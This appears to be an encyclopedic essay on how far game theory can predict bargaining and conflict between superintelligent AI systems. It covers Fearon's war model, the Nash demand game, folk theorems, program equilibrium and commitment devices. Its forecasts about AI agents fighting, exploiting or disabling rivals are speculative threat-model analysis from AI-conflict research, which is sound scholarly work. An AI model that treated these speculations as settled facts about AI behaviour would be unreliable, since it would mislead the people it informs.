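# Multiple equilibria and the limits of predicting how superintelligent agents would bargain

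## What game theory assumes and what it leaves open

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as their own. A game has *players*, who may be people, firms, states or machines. Each player has a set of *strategies*, which are complete plans of action, and each outcome gives each player a *payoff*, a number that measures how much that player wants it. Economists use such models to study auctions and wage talks, and political scientists use them to study arms races and wars. More speculatively, some researchers have used them to study how superintelligent agents, meaning AI systems far more capable than humans at almost any intellectual task, would bargain with one another and whether they would ever fight.

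The theory's central concept is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Many games have several. This *equilibrium multiplicity* makes outcomes hard to predict, because some equilibria may be peaceful and others ruinous, while the players are equally rational in all of them. *Equilibrium selection* means both whatever determines which equilibrium the players reach and the theories that try to explain it. Among humans, habit, law and shared culture do much to determine the outcome. It is far less clear what would determine it among agents that nobody has built yet, and therefore how much anyone can predict about them.

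### Bargaining under the threat of war

The standard model of bargaining between parties who can also fight comes from political science. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) began by asking why two sides go to war when it destroys things they both value. They could instead agree beforehand on a settlement that reflects their chances in the war, and keep what the fighting would have destroyed.

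Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A takes everything with probability *p* and B with probability 1 − *p*. Fighting also reduces A's payoff by *a* and B's by *b*, whoever wins. On average, war is worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. If A's chance of winning is 0.6 and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. These values are the *disagreement point*, the payoffs the players receive if they reach no agreement. They add up to 0.8 because the two states lose 0.2 between them by fighting, so any division that gives A more than 0.5 and less than 0.7 is better than war for both.

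In general the bargaining range runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*, so its width equals the combined cost of the war. A more destructive war therefore widens the range of settlements that both sides would prefer to fighting, but it also gives them more to disagree about. If the war cost each side 0.3 instead of 0.1, A's share could lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9. The result assumes that there is some true probability that A would win, that neither side likes to gamble over the stakes, and that the prize is finely divisible. Fearon thought none of these assumptions especially strong.

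This model doesn't determine which division within the range the players will agree on. An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if no change could make one player better off without making another worse off. Requiring efficiency rules out war, but it allows every division of the whole territory, since moving A's share from 0.52 to 0.68 only takes from B what it gives to A. Adding a bargaining procedure selects a division, but different procedures select different ones. If A can make a single final offer and B will accept anything better than war, A asks for just under 0.7. If B makes the final offer, A gets barely more than 0.5. Two parties with no authority above them would first have to agree on who makes the final offer, which means bargaining over the same shares.

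### The Nash demand game

A second small game, which economists now call the Nash demand game, makes the number of equilibria easier to see. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) describes two ways to solve a bargaining problem. A theorist can write down axioms that any solution should satisfy and show that only one outcome satisfies them, or can model the negotiation as a game in which each player acts alone. The second approach led to the demand game.

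Two players have 100 units to share. Each names a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets what they asked for; otherwise, both get nothing. Suppose A demands 70 and B demands 30. If A asked for more, the total would exceed 100 and A would get nothing, and if A asked for less, A would receive less. The same goes for B, so the pair of demands is a Nash equilibrium. So is every other exact division, such as 50 and 50 or 99 and 1. Both players demanding 100 is also an equilibrium. They get nothing, but neither can do better by changing only their own demand, because any demand made against a demand of 100 yields nothing.

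That last equilibrium looks contrived, and it is fragile because a player who suspects that the other might ask for a little less than everything does better with some smaller demand. But players can also fail to agree in other equilibria. Suppose that each player demands 40 with probability 2/3 and 60 with probability 1/3. A demand of 40 always succeeds. A demand of 60 succeeds only when the other player asks for 40, so it also yields 40 on average. A demand of 50 fails against 60 too, and yields only about 33 on average. No other demand does better than 40, so neither player gains by changing strategy, yet one time in nine both ask for 60 and get nothing. If the two possible demands are instead 10 and 90, each player asks for 10 with probability only 1/9 in equilibrium, and they fail to agree 64 times out of 81. This simple game therefore has some equilibria in which the players always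 agree and others in which they almost never do.

The two games can also be combined, so that A and B from the war model make simultaneous demands for territory and go to war if the demands are incompatible. If A demands 0.8 and B demands 0.6, A can avoid war only by accepting 0.4, which is worse than the 0.5 it expects from fighting, and B can avoid war only by accepting 0.2, which is worse than the 0.3 it expects. War is therefore an equilibrium, even though both sides know the odds and the costs and would prefer any of a range of settlements to fighting.

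This is in tension with Fearon's conclusion that fully rational states go to war only because they have private information that they have reason to misrepresent, or because they cannot commit themselves to keep a bargain. (Fearon found a third route, stakes that the parties cannot divide, logically tenable but less convincing.) The clash between demands of 0.8 and 0.6 involves neither private information nor a broken bargain. But it requires that neither side can revise its demand after hearing the other's. If they had another round of talks, both would have good reason to demand less. So the example applies only where agents can bind themselves to a demand before they know what the other side has done.

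### What rationality alone implies

In an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently showed that rational players need not reach one. Both asked what an observer could infer about play from the players' rationality and information alone. Rationality here means choosing whatever has the highest expected payoff given one's beliefs. It is *common knowledge* if everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

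Common knowledge of rationality implies only that players will choose *rationalizable* strategies. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief consistent with everyone being rational, everyone knowing that everyone is, and so on. We can find these strategies by removing every strategy that is not a best reply to any belief, then removing those that were best replies only to beliefs involving removed strategies, and repeating until no more can be removed.

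In the demand game, no demand is eliminated. Suppose A demands 60 because A believes B will demand 40. A thinks B will do this because B expects A to demand 60, and that B expects this because B thinks A is counting on B to demand 40. These beliefs support one another and involve no error of reasoning. But B may reason the same way with the roles reversed. Both then demand 60 and get nothing, because each had a coherent but false belief about what the other would demand. This outcome is not an equilibrium, since either player could have gained by demanding 40.

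Bernheim gave a starker example of the gap, using a game with only one Nash equilibrium. Each player has four strategies, and the equilibrium gives each a payoff of 3. Two other strategies for each player are also rationalizable, because they support one another in a loop of conjectures like the one above. If the players use only these strategies and are equally good at guessing, each can expect 3.5. They would rather not play the equilibrium, and the definition of rationality doesn't require them to. Bernheim wrote that whether people will converge on an equilibrium is a question "of psychology, not rationality".

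*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) gives sufficient conditions for a Nash equilibrium. If each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will do, their choices form an equilibrium by definition. Players may instead have only *conjectures*, which are probabilities about one another's choices. With two players, the conjectures form an equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows the other's conjecture. If B knows A's conjecture, A's payoffs and that A is rational, then every action B thinks A might take must be a best reply to A's conjecture. The same holds with the roles reversed, so the two conjectures are best replies to each other.

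This condition rules out the case in which both players ask for 60 because each is wrongly confident that the other will ask for 40. If A knew that B expected A to ask for 40, A would see that a rational B would ask for 60, and A would no longer have reason to ask for 60. It allows the equilibrium in which each player asks for 40 or 60 with some probability. Those probabilities can represent what each player believes about the other's demand, and even if both players know these beliefs, both can still ask for 60.

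Aumann and Brandenburger showed that with three or more players, the conjectures must also be common knowledge and the players must have a *common prior*, meaning that their beliefs start from the same probability distribution and differ only because of private information. *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory*, a survey of the field, concludes that such justifications of Nash equilibrium are unsatisfying, partly because of the need for a common prior.

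It is a strong assumption that a player knows what another player believes about them. Aumann and Brandenburger offered a modest example of how this could happen, in which a person buying a car may know what statistics the salesman has seen about how customers haggle, and so may know what the salesman expects. That knowledge depends on a record of earlier customers. Two agents of a new kind, meeting for the first time, would have no such record and would need some other way to learn each other's expectations. Even if they found one, the conditions would not determine which equilibrium they play, because Aumann and Brandenburger also showed that every Nash equilibrium of a game is compatible with those conditions. In the demand game, the conditions are as consistent with demands of 50 and 50 as with 99 and 1, or with 100 and 100.

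### Uncertain payoffs and plain irrationality

Bargaining can also be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to multiple equilibria, such as uncertainty about payoffs, including the odds and costs of a fight. Fearon illustrated this with two parties who have $100 to divide and can fight for all of it at a cost of $20 each. If both put their chances of winning at one half, each expects to net $30 from fighting, and many divisions would give both more than that. If each is sure of winning, each expects to net $80, and no division of $100 can give both that much.

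Both sides might be sure of winning because they are carried away by national feeling, or because a war is too complicated for them to reason through. Both are failures of rationality, at least on the strict view Fearon adopted from the game theorist John Harsanyi, which holds that rational agents with the same information reach the same probabilities. Otherwise, each side must know something the other does not, for example about its own weapons or allies. They could resolve the disagreement by talking, but each has an incentive to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal.

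Chance plays a large part even in this setting. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* argues that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. This seriously limits prediction, but the limit comes from what the parties do not know about each other.

Multiple equilibria limit prediction in a different way from private information and error. Suppose an observer knows all the payoffs, and the players have no secrets and make no mistakes. The observer still cannot say how the players of the demand game will divide the 100 units. Better information about the other side helps with private information, and better reasoning helps with error, but neither determines which equilibrium the players will reach.

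One also cannot assume that great capability removes the other two sources. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems, Clifton (2020) warned that such systems may not be well described as rational agents. Training by trial and selection could leave them with a mix of decision-making habits that no set of payoffs captures neatly.

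### Would rational agents ever fight?

Many people find it hard to believe that truly intelligent agents would go to war, because war wastes resources and a mind far better than ours would surely see that and find a way to avoid it. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023), a reply to views common among people who discuss AI risk, disputes this intuition, though there are reasons for it beyond optimism.

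Whenever the assumptions of the war model hold, there is a bargaining range, a set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Powell (2006) argued that this is true even when the stakes cannot be divided, and Clifton applied the point to machines, proposing that two sides who trust a simulation of the war could let it decide who gets the territory. With the figures used above, A wins the simulated war 60 per cent of the time, so it can expect 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it would expect from fighting, while B can expect 0.4 instead of 0.3. States have no such simulator, but advanced AI systems might be able to build one and to inspect each other closely enough to trust it.

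Disagreements about who would win should also shrink, since rational parties learn from how the other side bargains. In *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, Fearon acknowledged that this pushes fully rational parties towards a rapid settlement, but he also showed why they may not reach one. Accepting an offer reveals that a party might have accepted a worse one. If the other side cannot commit to keeping the offer, and could replace it with a harsher one, prolonged fighting may be the best option available.

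War is always wasteful *ex post*, compared with the settlement both sides could have had, but DiGiovanni objects that this does not make every strategy that risks war a mistake *ex ante*, given what the agent knew when it chose. An agent that expects most opponents to yield may find it worthwhile to make a harsh demand and accept a small chance of disaster. DiGiovanni also distinguishes two problems that are both called cooperation. In a collective action problem, the agents agree on the outcome they want and only need a way to get there, which greater capability may well provide. In a bargaining problem, they want different efficient outcomes. The simulated war is one improvement on fighting, and A may hold out for one it likes better. If war is terrible enough, each side would be better off surrendering the whole prize than fighting, and each can use that argument to press the other to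 yield.

Torges makes a similar point in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, arguing that a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev might still have failed to avoid catastrophe in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Torges accepts that advanced systems might reason their way to a bargaining rule both could accept, but sees no guarantee that training will produce systems inclined to do so. Any rule they considered would favour one of them, so choosing the rule would itself be a bargaining problem.

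These replies refute the claim that rational agents *never* fight, but they are much weaker against the claim that such agents rarely would. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, partly because a wider range of opponents will accept a fair demand than a greedy one. It seems sensible to read the intuition this way, as a reason to expect settlement in most cases whose strength depends on what the agents believe about one another.

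### The argument from multiplicity

A more sceptical line of thought holds that nobody is in a position to make even that forecast. It runs as follows.

1. Rationality, even when it is common knowledge, leaves many outcomes open, and costly conflict is among them.
2. What chooses among these outcomes is the players' priors (the probabilities they start from), focal points (options that players converge on because they stand out) and history.
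3. Theory cannot supply these for superintelligent agents that do not yet exist.
4. Predictions that such agents will fight are therefore underdetermined.
5. Observation cannot settle those predictions either, even in principle.

The demand game supports the first premise for a single encounter, and the folk theorems show that the set of equilibrium outcomes is even larger when the same players repeat a game. Bernheim supports the second premise by treating any theory of which equilibrium people will expect as a psychological hypothesis. Torges applies this idea to machines. No uniquely rational rule determines an agent's prior beliefs about its counterparts, so these could come from the random numbers developers use to initialise a neural network, or from incidental features of its training environment.

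The third premise is stronger than the logical point that rationality does not fix a prior. It holds that no theory could work out which priors a given way of building agents would tend to produce. A theory of training might do that without being a theory of rationality. Another route is Nash's axiomatic approach, which gives a single solution to each bargaining problem, but only if the agents have some reason to accept the axioms.

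In the fourth premise, "underdetermined" means only that theory does not single out one outcome. Some outcomes may still be more likely than others, and a forecaster may still have grounds for a prediction. DiGiovanni grants that conflict between rational agents is possible and still makes a forecast. If the premise does weaken predictions of war, it weakens confident predictions of peace just as much.

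The fifth premise does not follow from the others, since someone could accept the first four and still expect to learn the answer by watching AI systems bargain. Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* examines a related difficulty for the agents themselves. When several models of a counterpart fit the same behaviour, observing that behaviour may not reveal which model is right. But this is a problem with particular kinds of evidence. To justify "even in principle", a sceptic would have to show that no experiment, inspection of the agents' code or record of their earlier dealings could make one prediction more credible than another.

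## Repeated games and the folk theorem

The demand game has even more equilibria when the same players meet repeatedly, because each can make its behaviour depend on what the other did in earlier rounds. Even a game with a single equilibrium can have a huge range of them when it is repeated. The *folk theorem*, a family of theorems with different assumptions, describes this range. It got its name because game theorists knew the basic idea long before anyone published it.

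### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so rational players who meet once will both defect and get 1, though both would prefer 3.

Suppose they play the same game without end, and each values a payoff in the next round at *δ* times the same payoff now. This *discount factor* lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a patient player. It can also represent the chance that there will be a next round. A player who doesn't mind waiting but thinks the relationship has a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round has a discount factor of 0.9.

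One strategy is to cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. If both players follow it, each gets 3 in every round, for a discounted total of 3/(1 − *δ*). A player who defects gets 5 in that round but only 1 in each later round, for a total of 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperating is at least as good when *δ* is 1/2 or more, so moderately patient players can sustain cooperation without outside enforcement.

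The same threat can sustain much less equal arrangements. If A defects every other round while B always cooperates, and any departure from this pattern triggers permanent defection, A averages 4 per round and B averages 1.5. When *δ* is at least about 0.84, B goes along with this because permanent defection would give B only 1 per round. If the players are more patient, A can defect unpunished in just under two thirds of rounds, averaging nearly 4.33 while B averages barely more than 1. The reverse, in which B exploits A, is also an equilibrium, as is constant defection.

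### What the theorem says

The worst A can do to B is to defect, and B can then get 1 by defecting too, so B's average cannot fall below 1 in any equilibrium. This is B's *minimax payoff*, the lowest payoff the other players can hold a player to when that player replies as well as possible. A combination of payoffs is *feasible* if the players can produce it on average by switching between outcomes of the one-round game over time or by choosing among them with a random signal that they all see.

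According to the classical folk theorem, if the players of an infinitely repeated game are patient enough, every feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player more than its minimax payoff is the average result of some Nash equilibrium. These equilibria rely on a threat to hold any deviator to its minimax payoff forever. But carrying out that threat may hurt the punishers too, and if they would rather not do it, a deviator has little reason to believe them. Theorists therefore usually require a *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, in which the strategies form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points reached only after a deviation.

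*A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) proves the simplest version of the folk theorem for subgame-perfect equilibria. It covers any feasible payoffs that give every player more than they get in some Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. If the players are patient enough, a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game yields those payoffs on average. After a deviation, the players play the one-round equilibrium forever, and none of them can gain by departing from it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the theorem covers all feasible payoffs above the minimax payoffs, because mutual defection gives both players their minimax payoffs. In many other games, every one-round equilibrium gives the players more than their minimax payoffs, and Friedman's theorem doesn't cover the payoffs in between.

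Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, extended the result to those outcomes. With two players, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can yield any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than their minimax payoff, if the discount factor is close enough to 1. With more players, the same holds if the set of such payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. Roughly, this *dimensionality condition* means that the players' payoffs can vary independently. Rasmusen (1992) later extended the theorem from average payoffs to observed behaviour.

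### Making punishment worthwhile

The difficult part of the proof is giving the punishers a reason to punish. When players do not discount the future, a chain of threats is enough. The others punish a deviator for just long enough to wipe out its gain, they punish anyone who fails to take part, and so on. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that this can fail when players discount the future. If punishing hurts the punisher more than the victim, each punishment in the chain has to last longer than the one before, and rounds in the distant future count for too little to make the longer punishments much worse.

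In their solution for two players, both punish at once. The players follow an agreed path until one of them leaves it. Each then holds the other to its minimax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the path. If either player fails to carry out its part of the punishment, the punishment starts over. A player who shirks can get no more than its minimax payoff in that round and delays the return to the agreed path, so it does better to complete the punishment.

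Three or more players may be unable to punish one another all at once. In that case they punish only the deviator, and afterwards those who took part receive a slightly higher average payoff for the rest of the game. A punisher who shirks loses this reward and becomes the next target. The dimensionality condition ensures that the players can reward the punishers without also rewarding the one they punished.

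Fudenberg and Maskin gave an example where this is impossible. Three players each pick one of two options, and all of them get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two can hold the third to 0 by picking different options, yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players an average payoff below 1/4. Whatever the players do, at least one can get 1/4 or more by changing its choice, and the others cannot lower that player's payoff without lowering their own equally. Later work relaxed the condition. Smith (1995) recounts in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* that it is enough for no two players to have equivalent payoffs, and that where some do, a folk theorem still holds with a higher minimum payoff.

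Even players who want exactly the same thing can therefore end up in a terrible equilibrium. jessicata's blog post *Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems* (2023) describes 100 prisoners who each set a dial between 30 and 100 in each round. The temperature in Celsius is the average of the dials, and everyone wants it as low as possible. They all choose 99. If anyone chooses less, they all choose 100 in the next round, and if anyone chooses less than 100 in that round, they all choose 100 again in the one after. A prisoner who turns the dial down from 99 to 30 lowers the temperature by 0.69 degrees in that round and raises it by 1 degree in the next. With a discount factor of at least 0.7, nobody gains by deviating, even during a punishment, so this is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

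Many readers found the example absurd, with some good reasons. If two prisoners chose 30, the temperature would fall to 98.6 even with everyone else at 100, so any pair who could act together would escape the equilibrium. One reader of a follow-up post, *Explaining "Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems"*, simulated agents that tended to switch to whichever of four strategies had earned more. They began with random strategies, and in all ten runs everyone ended up choosing 30. The folk theorem shows that an equilibrium exists, but not how players would reach it or how likely they are to stay in it.

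### Two ideas of fairness

A problem that is harder to dismiss arises when each player has a reasonable equilibrium in mind but not the same one. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) illustrates this with an uneven version of Chicken, a game in which each player can yield or stand firm and both do very badly if neither yields. If only player 2 yields, player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets −1. If only player 1 yields, player 1 gets −1.5 and player 2 gets 2.

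Suppose the players repeat this game indefinitely. They might think it fair to take turns yielding, which gives player 1 an average of 1.75 and player 2 an average of 0.5. They might instead want equal payoffs, in which case player 1 yields twelve times for every seven times that player 2 does, and each averages about 0.9. Player 2 might ask for even more, since it can hold player 1 down to −1.5, while player 1 can only hold player 2 down to −1. By the folk theorem, all of these outcomes can be equilibria, sustained by long punishments for anyone who departs from the schedule.

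Suppose player 1 follows the strategy for taking turns and player 2 follows the one for equal payoffs. Player 1 plans to stand firm in half the rounds and player 2 in twelve out of nineteen. Even if their schedules overlap as little as possible, they will clash in about 13 per cent of rounds. Each will also think the other has broken the rules and start to punish it. In Chicken, a player punishes by standing firm, so the clashes can multiply until neither ever yields. Each player chose a strategy that belongs to an equilibrium, but the two strategies don't form an equilibrium together, and both players would regret the result. Clifton concluded that choosing an equilibrium strategy isn't enough, because it can do arbitrarily badly against a strategy from a different equilibrium.

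Clifton saw some hope in talks before play begins, since both sides want to avoid clashes. They would still disagree about which schedule to adopt, but disagreeing at that stage need not harm either side.

### Known endings

The folk theorem seems to depend on a game that never ends. If players of the Prisoner's Dilemma know which round is the last, they will defect in it, because they can't be punished afterwards. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

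Benoit and Krishna (1985) showed in *Finitely Repeated Games* that this unravelling does not always happen. If each player does better in some equilibria of the one-round game than in others, the players can end with good equilibria if no one has deviated, and with the deviator's worst equilibrium if someone has. That threat deters deviation in the rounds just before the end, and ordinary punishments deter it earlier. Under weak conditions, a long enough game has equilibria with payoffs close to any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their minimax payoff.

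Smith later found the exact dividing line between two outcomes, with "no middle ground". Either the equilibria come to fill the whole range as the game gets longer, or some players receive the same payoff in every equilibrium, however long the game. The threat of a worse ending needn't apply to every player directly. In one of Smith's examples, only one of three players has more than one equilibrium payoff in the one-round game. The prospect of a better or worse ending can make that player willing to help discipline a second, and the two of them can then discipline the third, though this takes at least 19 rounds.

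Bargaining games such as Chicken and the demand game have several equilibria even when played only once. Chicken has one in which player 1 yields and another in which player 2 does, and the demand game has one for every pair of demands that exactly divides the surplus. A known last round therefore does little to narrow the outcomes of repeated bargaining, although it rules out cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only one equilibrium when played once.

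An infinite game does not guarantee many outcomes either. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, described an endless Prisoner's Dilemma in which the discount factor starts high and declines towards 1/2. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player loses 3. Permanent punishment can deter defection only if the discount factor is at least 3/5. The players know that it will eventually fall below that and that both will then defect, so neither has a reason to cooperate earlier. If a lone defector gets 4 instead, the required factor is 1/2. The discount factor always stays above that, so patient players regain the full range of outcomes. Benoît and Krishna concluded that the length of the game matters less than whether its final part, long or short, contains a severe enough threat.

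Slight doubts about the other player's rationality can also supply such a threat. Fudenberg and Maskin considered two players who each have a small chance of being "crazy", meaning that they follow a fixed rule, such as cooperating until someone defects. Until near the end, a rational player does best to act as the crazy one would. By varying the rule, they could obtain nearly any payoffs above the minimax payoffs in a long enough game, however small the chance of craziness. The outcome then depends on what kind of irrationality the players suspect in each other.

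### Impatience, poor information and taking turns

Impatience narrows the range of equilibrium outcomes, sometimes abruptly. In Fudenberg and Maskin's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, players with a discount factor below 1/2 defect in every round, and at exactly 1/2 many other equilibria appear at once. The threshold depends on the payoffs and on the pattern of play. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, steady cooperation also requires a discount factor of at least 1/2, but taking turns exploiting each other requires only 1/4.

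The theorem also assumes that every player sees what the others did. It can still hold when information is noisy if all the players see the same signals and can tell from them, at least statistically, who deviated. It is harder to extend to private signals, because one player may think a deviation has occurred when another does not.

In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) required strategies to remain in equilibrium at every sufficiently high discount factor, so that players need not know exactly how patient the others are or how long the game will last. When all moves are visible, most of the folk theorem still holds. The lowest payoffs may no longer be achievable, because the harshest punishments can require the punishers to randomise, which they will do only if their rewards are tuned to the exact discount factor. In one example, this raises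 a player's minimum payoff from 0.5 to 0.75. But if each player sees only a private signal, and the signals are independent given the actions, players of the Prisoner's Dilemma defect in every round. Economists call results like this, in which repetition adds nothing, *anti-folk theorems*.

The timing of moves can also remove equilibria. Suppose the 100 prisoners adjusted their dials one at a time, and each dial stayed fixed until its owner's next turn. A patient prisoner could set 30. Because all the prisoners want the same thing, neither the next prisoner nor anyone after that has a reason to bring about a worse future than the one they would get if everyone in turn chose 30. The equilibrium at 99 therefore disappears. This argument depends on the players having identical interests. In Chicken, a player who moves second may prefer to hold out, because it prefers a different outcome from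 the one the first mover is aiming for.

### Whether players could find an equilibrium

Another objection is that the equilibria exist but probably no one could compute them. In *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) proved that finding even an approximate equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game with three or more players is as hard as finding one for a one-round game with one fewer player. Computer scientists think there is probably no efficient general method for solving the one-round problem. With three players, it can be hard even to work out how severely two of them can punish the third.

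The proof takes an ordinary game and adds a "kibitzer", who picks one of the players and suggests a different action. If that action would have earned the player more, the player pays the kibitzer the difference; if less, the kibitzer pays the player. The kibitzer can profit unless the others are playing an equilibrium of the original game. A method for finding an equilibrium of the repeated game with the kibitzer would therefore also find one for the original game.

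Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accepted Borgs and colleagues' proof but disputed their conclusion. Borgs and colleagues let a deviating player use unlimited computing power and did not let players remember the results of earlier computations. Halpern and colleagues gave players limited computing power and some memory, and assumed that secure public-key encryption exists. Under these assumptions, there is an efficient way to find an approximate equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the players repeat a fixed sequence of moves. If one deviates, the others use their moves to share an encrypted random number, which they use to coordinate punishments the deviator cannot predict.

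The objection never applied to two players, since an efficient method for finding equilibria already existed for them. For larger groups, the reply seems sound, since capable agents would surely have memory and could use encryption. Even if equilibria did turn out to be too hard to find, players who missed them all could still clash, as they do in Clifton's game.

### Long-lived agents and decisive encounters

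Superintelligent agents that expected to deal with one another for a long time would probably meet many of the theorem's conditions. They need not age or leave office, and if they interacted many times a second, they would hardly discount the next round. They could also keep complete records and carry out complicated punishments. Close monitoring would bring them nearer to the assumption that everyone sees every move, but monitoring that lets agents enforce cooperation also lets them enforce exploitation. If they could hide their actions from one another, fewer outcomes might be possible, but the remaining ones could be the bad ones, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma with private signals.

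It is less clear that they would keep playing the same game. An agent whose abilities were growing quickly might soon have little to fear from a rival's punishment, and one that could destroy its rival could avoid punishment altogether. Suppose that in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator has probability *d* of permanently disabling the cooperator and then getting 5 in every later round. If the attack fails, both defect forever. Permanent punishment now sustains cooperation only if *δ*(1 − *d*) is at least 1/2, so if the attack is more likely than not to succeed, punishment cannot sustain cooperation however patient the players are.

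A single decisive encounter is not a repeated game in the sense the folk theorem requires, because a victim can punish only if it survives and can still do harm. A series of smaller disputes that leads up to a decisive one may be different. If the last encounter is a demand game, it has some equilibria that favour one side, some that favour the other, and some that end in war, so it may contain the kind of threat that Benoît and Krishna describe. A long negotiation in which nothing changes hands until the end isn't a repeated game, because it has only one round of payoffs. The folk theorem then doesn't apply, but a forecaster still has to deal with the demand game's many equilibria. Agents who meet only once may have a substitute for repetition if they can commit in advance to how they will respond to each other's actions, and folk theorems exist for commitments of that kind too.

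## Binding commitments and readable programs

Fearon named the inability to commit to a bargain as one of the main reasons rational states go to war, so agents that can bind themselves reliably might fight less. An AI system could do this by rewriting its own code, or by handing a negotiation to a successor whose instructions the other side can inspect. These abilities would make some peaceful bargains possible that would otherwise collapse. They would also make many other outcomes possible, including exploitative and wasteful ones, even in a game played only once.

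### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied players who each submit a computer program to act for them. Each program can read the other's text before choosing an action. The idea goes back to John von Neumann, who explained that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in the players' choice of programs, so neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

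Suppose two players face the Prisoner's Dilemma once, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, even one that always cooperates, the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium outcome.

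The same method supports much less equal outcomes. Suppose that under the shared text, player A defects half the time and player B always cooperates, but each defects if the other's program is different. A's expected payoff is 4 and B's is 1.5. B accepts this because any other program would bring B at most 1. In the repeated game, B accepted these terms only if it was patient enough, but with readable programs patience doesn't matter, because A punishes a deviation in the same move.

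Tennenholtz proved that programs like these can produce any combination of payoffs that gives each player at least its minimax payoff, as long as the players can produce it by choosing their actions independently, with or without randomising. The general program specifies each player's part in producing the target outcome and in punishing any of the others. It compares the text of every other program with its own. If one differs, it does its part to hold the player who submitted that program to their minimax payoff.

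Some of the new equilibria are wasteful. In the demand game, suppose both players submit a program that demands 30 of the 100 units if the other program is identical and demands 100 otherwise. Each player gets 30 units, and the remaining 40 are lost. Without the programs, either player could have demanded 70 and got it, but now a player who submits a different program gets nothing because the other player's program demands all 100.

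*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) showed that every Nash equilibrium of the original game in which the players don't randomise survives when programs are readable, because players can submit programs that ignore each other's code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if A's program always defects, B can do no better than to submit one that always defects too. Readable programs therefore add cooperation to the possible outcomes without removing mutual defection.

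### Conditional commitments in general

Tennenholtz's programs choose their actions independently, so they cannot achieve some efficient outcomes. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes a game in which two players can each fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both relinquish, neither gets anything. Fighting is better whatever the other player does, so in the only Nash equilibrium both fight. If the players randomise independently, the highest equal payoff they can expect is about 3.1 each, because sometimes both fight and sometimes both relinquish. Taking turns to fight would give them 5 each on average, but they play only once.

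In Kalai and colleagues' model, each player can hand its decision to a *commitment device*, which might be a contract, a lawyer or a program. Each device responds to the other player's device, not to the action that the other device produces. Without that rule, commitments can contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements.

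Each device in their proof specifies a joint plan, a number between 0 and 1 that the player picks at random, and a fallback action. The plan might be, for example, that A fights and B relinquishes with probability one half, and the reverse otherwise. If both devices specify the same plan, they add the two numbers, drop anything before the decimal point, and use the result to pick one of the plan's outcomes. Neither player can bias this draw, because the result is random as long as either number is. If the plans differ, both players carry out their fallback actions, which in this game means fighting.

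Each player then expects 5 from the equal plan and at most 2 from any other choice. The same set of devices supports every feasible combination of average payoffs that gives both players at least 2, including 8 for one and 2 for the other. Commitments therefore expand the game's equilibrium payoffs from a single pair to a triangle of pairs. Kalai and colleagues proved a corresponding result for every two-player game with finitely many strategies and explained how to extend it to more players.

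Commitment in this model is voluntary. If a player declines to use a commitment device, the other player's device cannot respond to what that player does. Both players can therefore decline and fight, and neither would gain by offering a commitment that the other does not match.

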